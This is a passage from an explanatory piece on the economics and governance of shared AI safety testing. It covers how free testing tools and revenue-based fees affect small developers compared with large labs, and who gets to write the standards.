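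Sharing can reduce this burden. If the standards body gave away the testing software, scenarios and instructions, and this cut the startup's cost to $1 million, the startup would spend 5% of its revenue instead of 25%. The large lab would also save $4 million, but that would be a much smaller share of its revenue. Free tools therefore help small firms more, relative to their size, as long as those firms have the staff to use them and can afford to run the tests.

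Free tools don't resolve Gomez's objection about who makes the rules, because a small developer could receive excellent software and still have to pass a test that suits its rivals' products. OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025 that their tests contained assumptions about their own models, even though neither had meant to disadvantage the other. Smaller developers would need a vote on the standards and a chance to try new tests before they became compulsory.

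The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI doesn't yet offer this. According to 李, its founders had not settled who could join, and they didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Those left out avoid the cost for now, but once their models became capable enough, the authority could apply standards to them that the largest labs had already written.

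Permanently exempting small developers would also be risky, since a small company's model can be dangerous too. Ya Libnan reports that safety advocates worry about models that people can download and customise, because these may end up with few safeguards.

A club with open membership can't make labs pay by threatening to exclude them. It could instead charge members in proportion to their revenue. If the members had combined annual revenue of $100 billion and the club needed $50 million a year, each would pay 0.05% of its revenue. A startup with $20 million in revenue would pay $10,000, and a lab with $10 billion would pay $5 million for the same tests.
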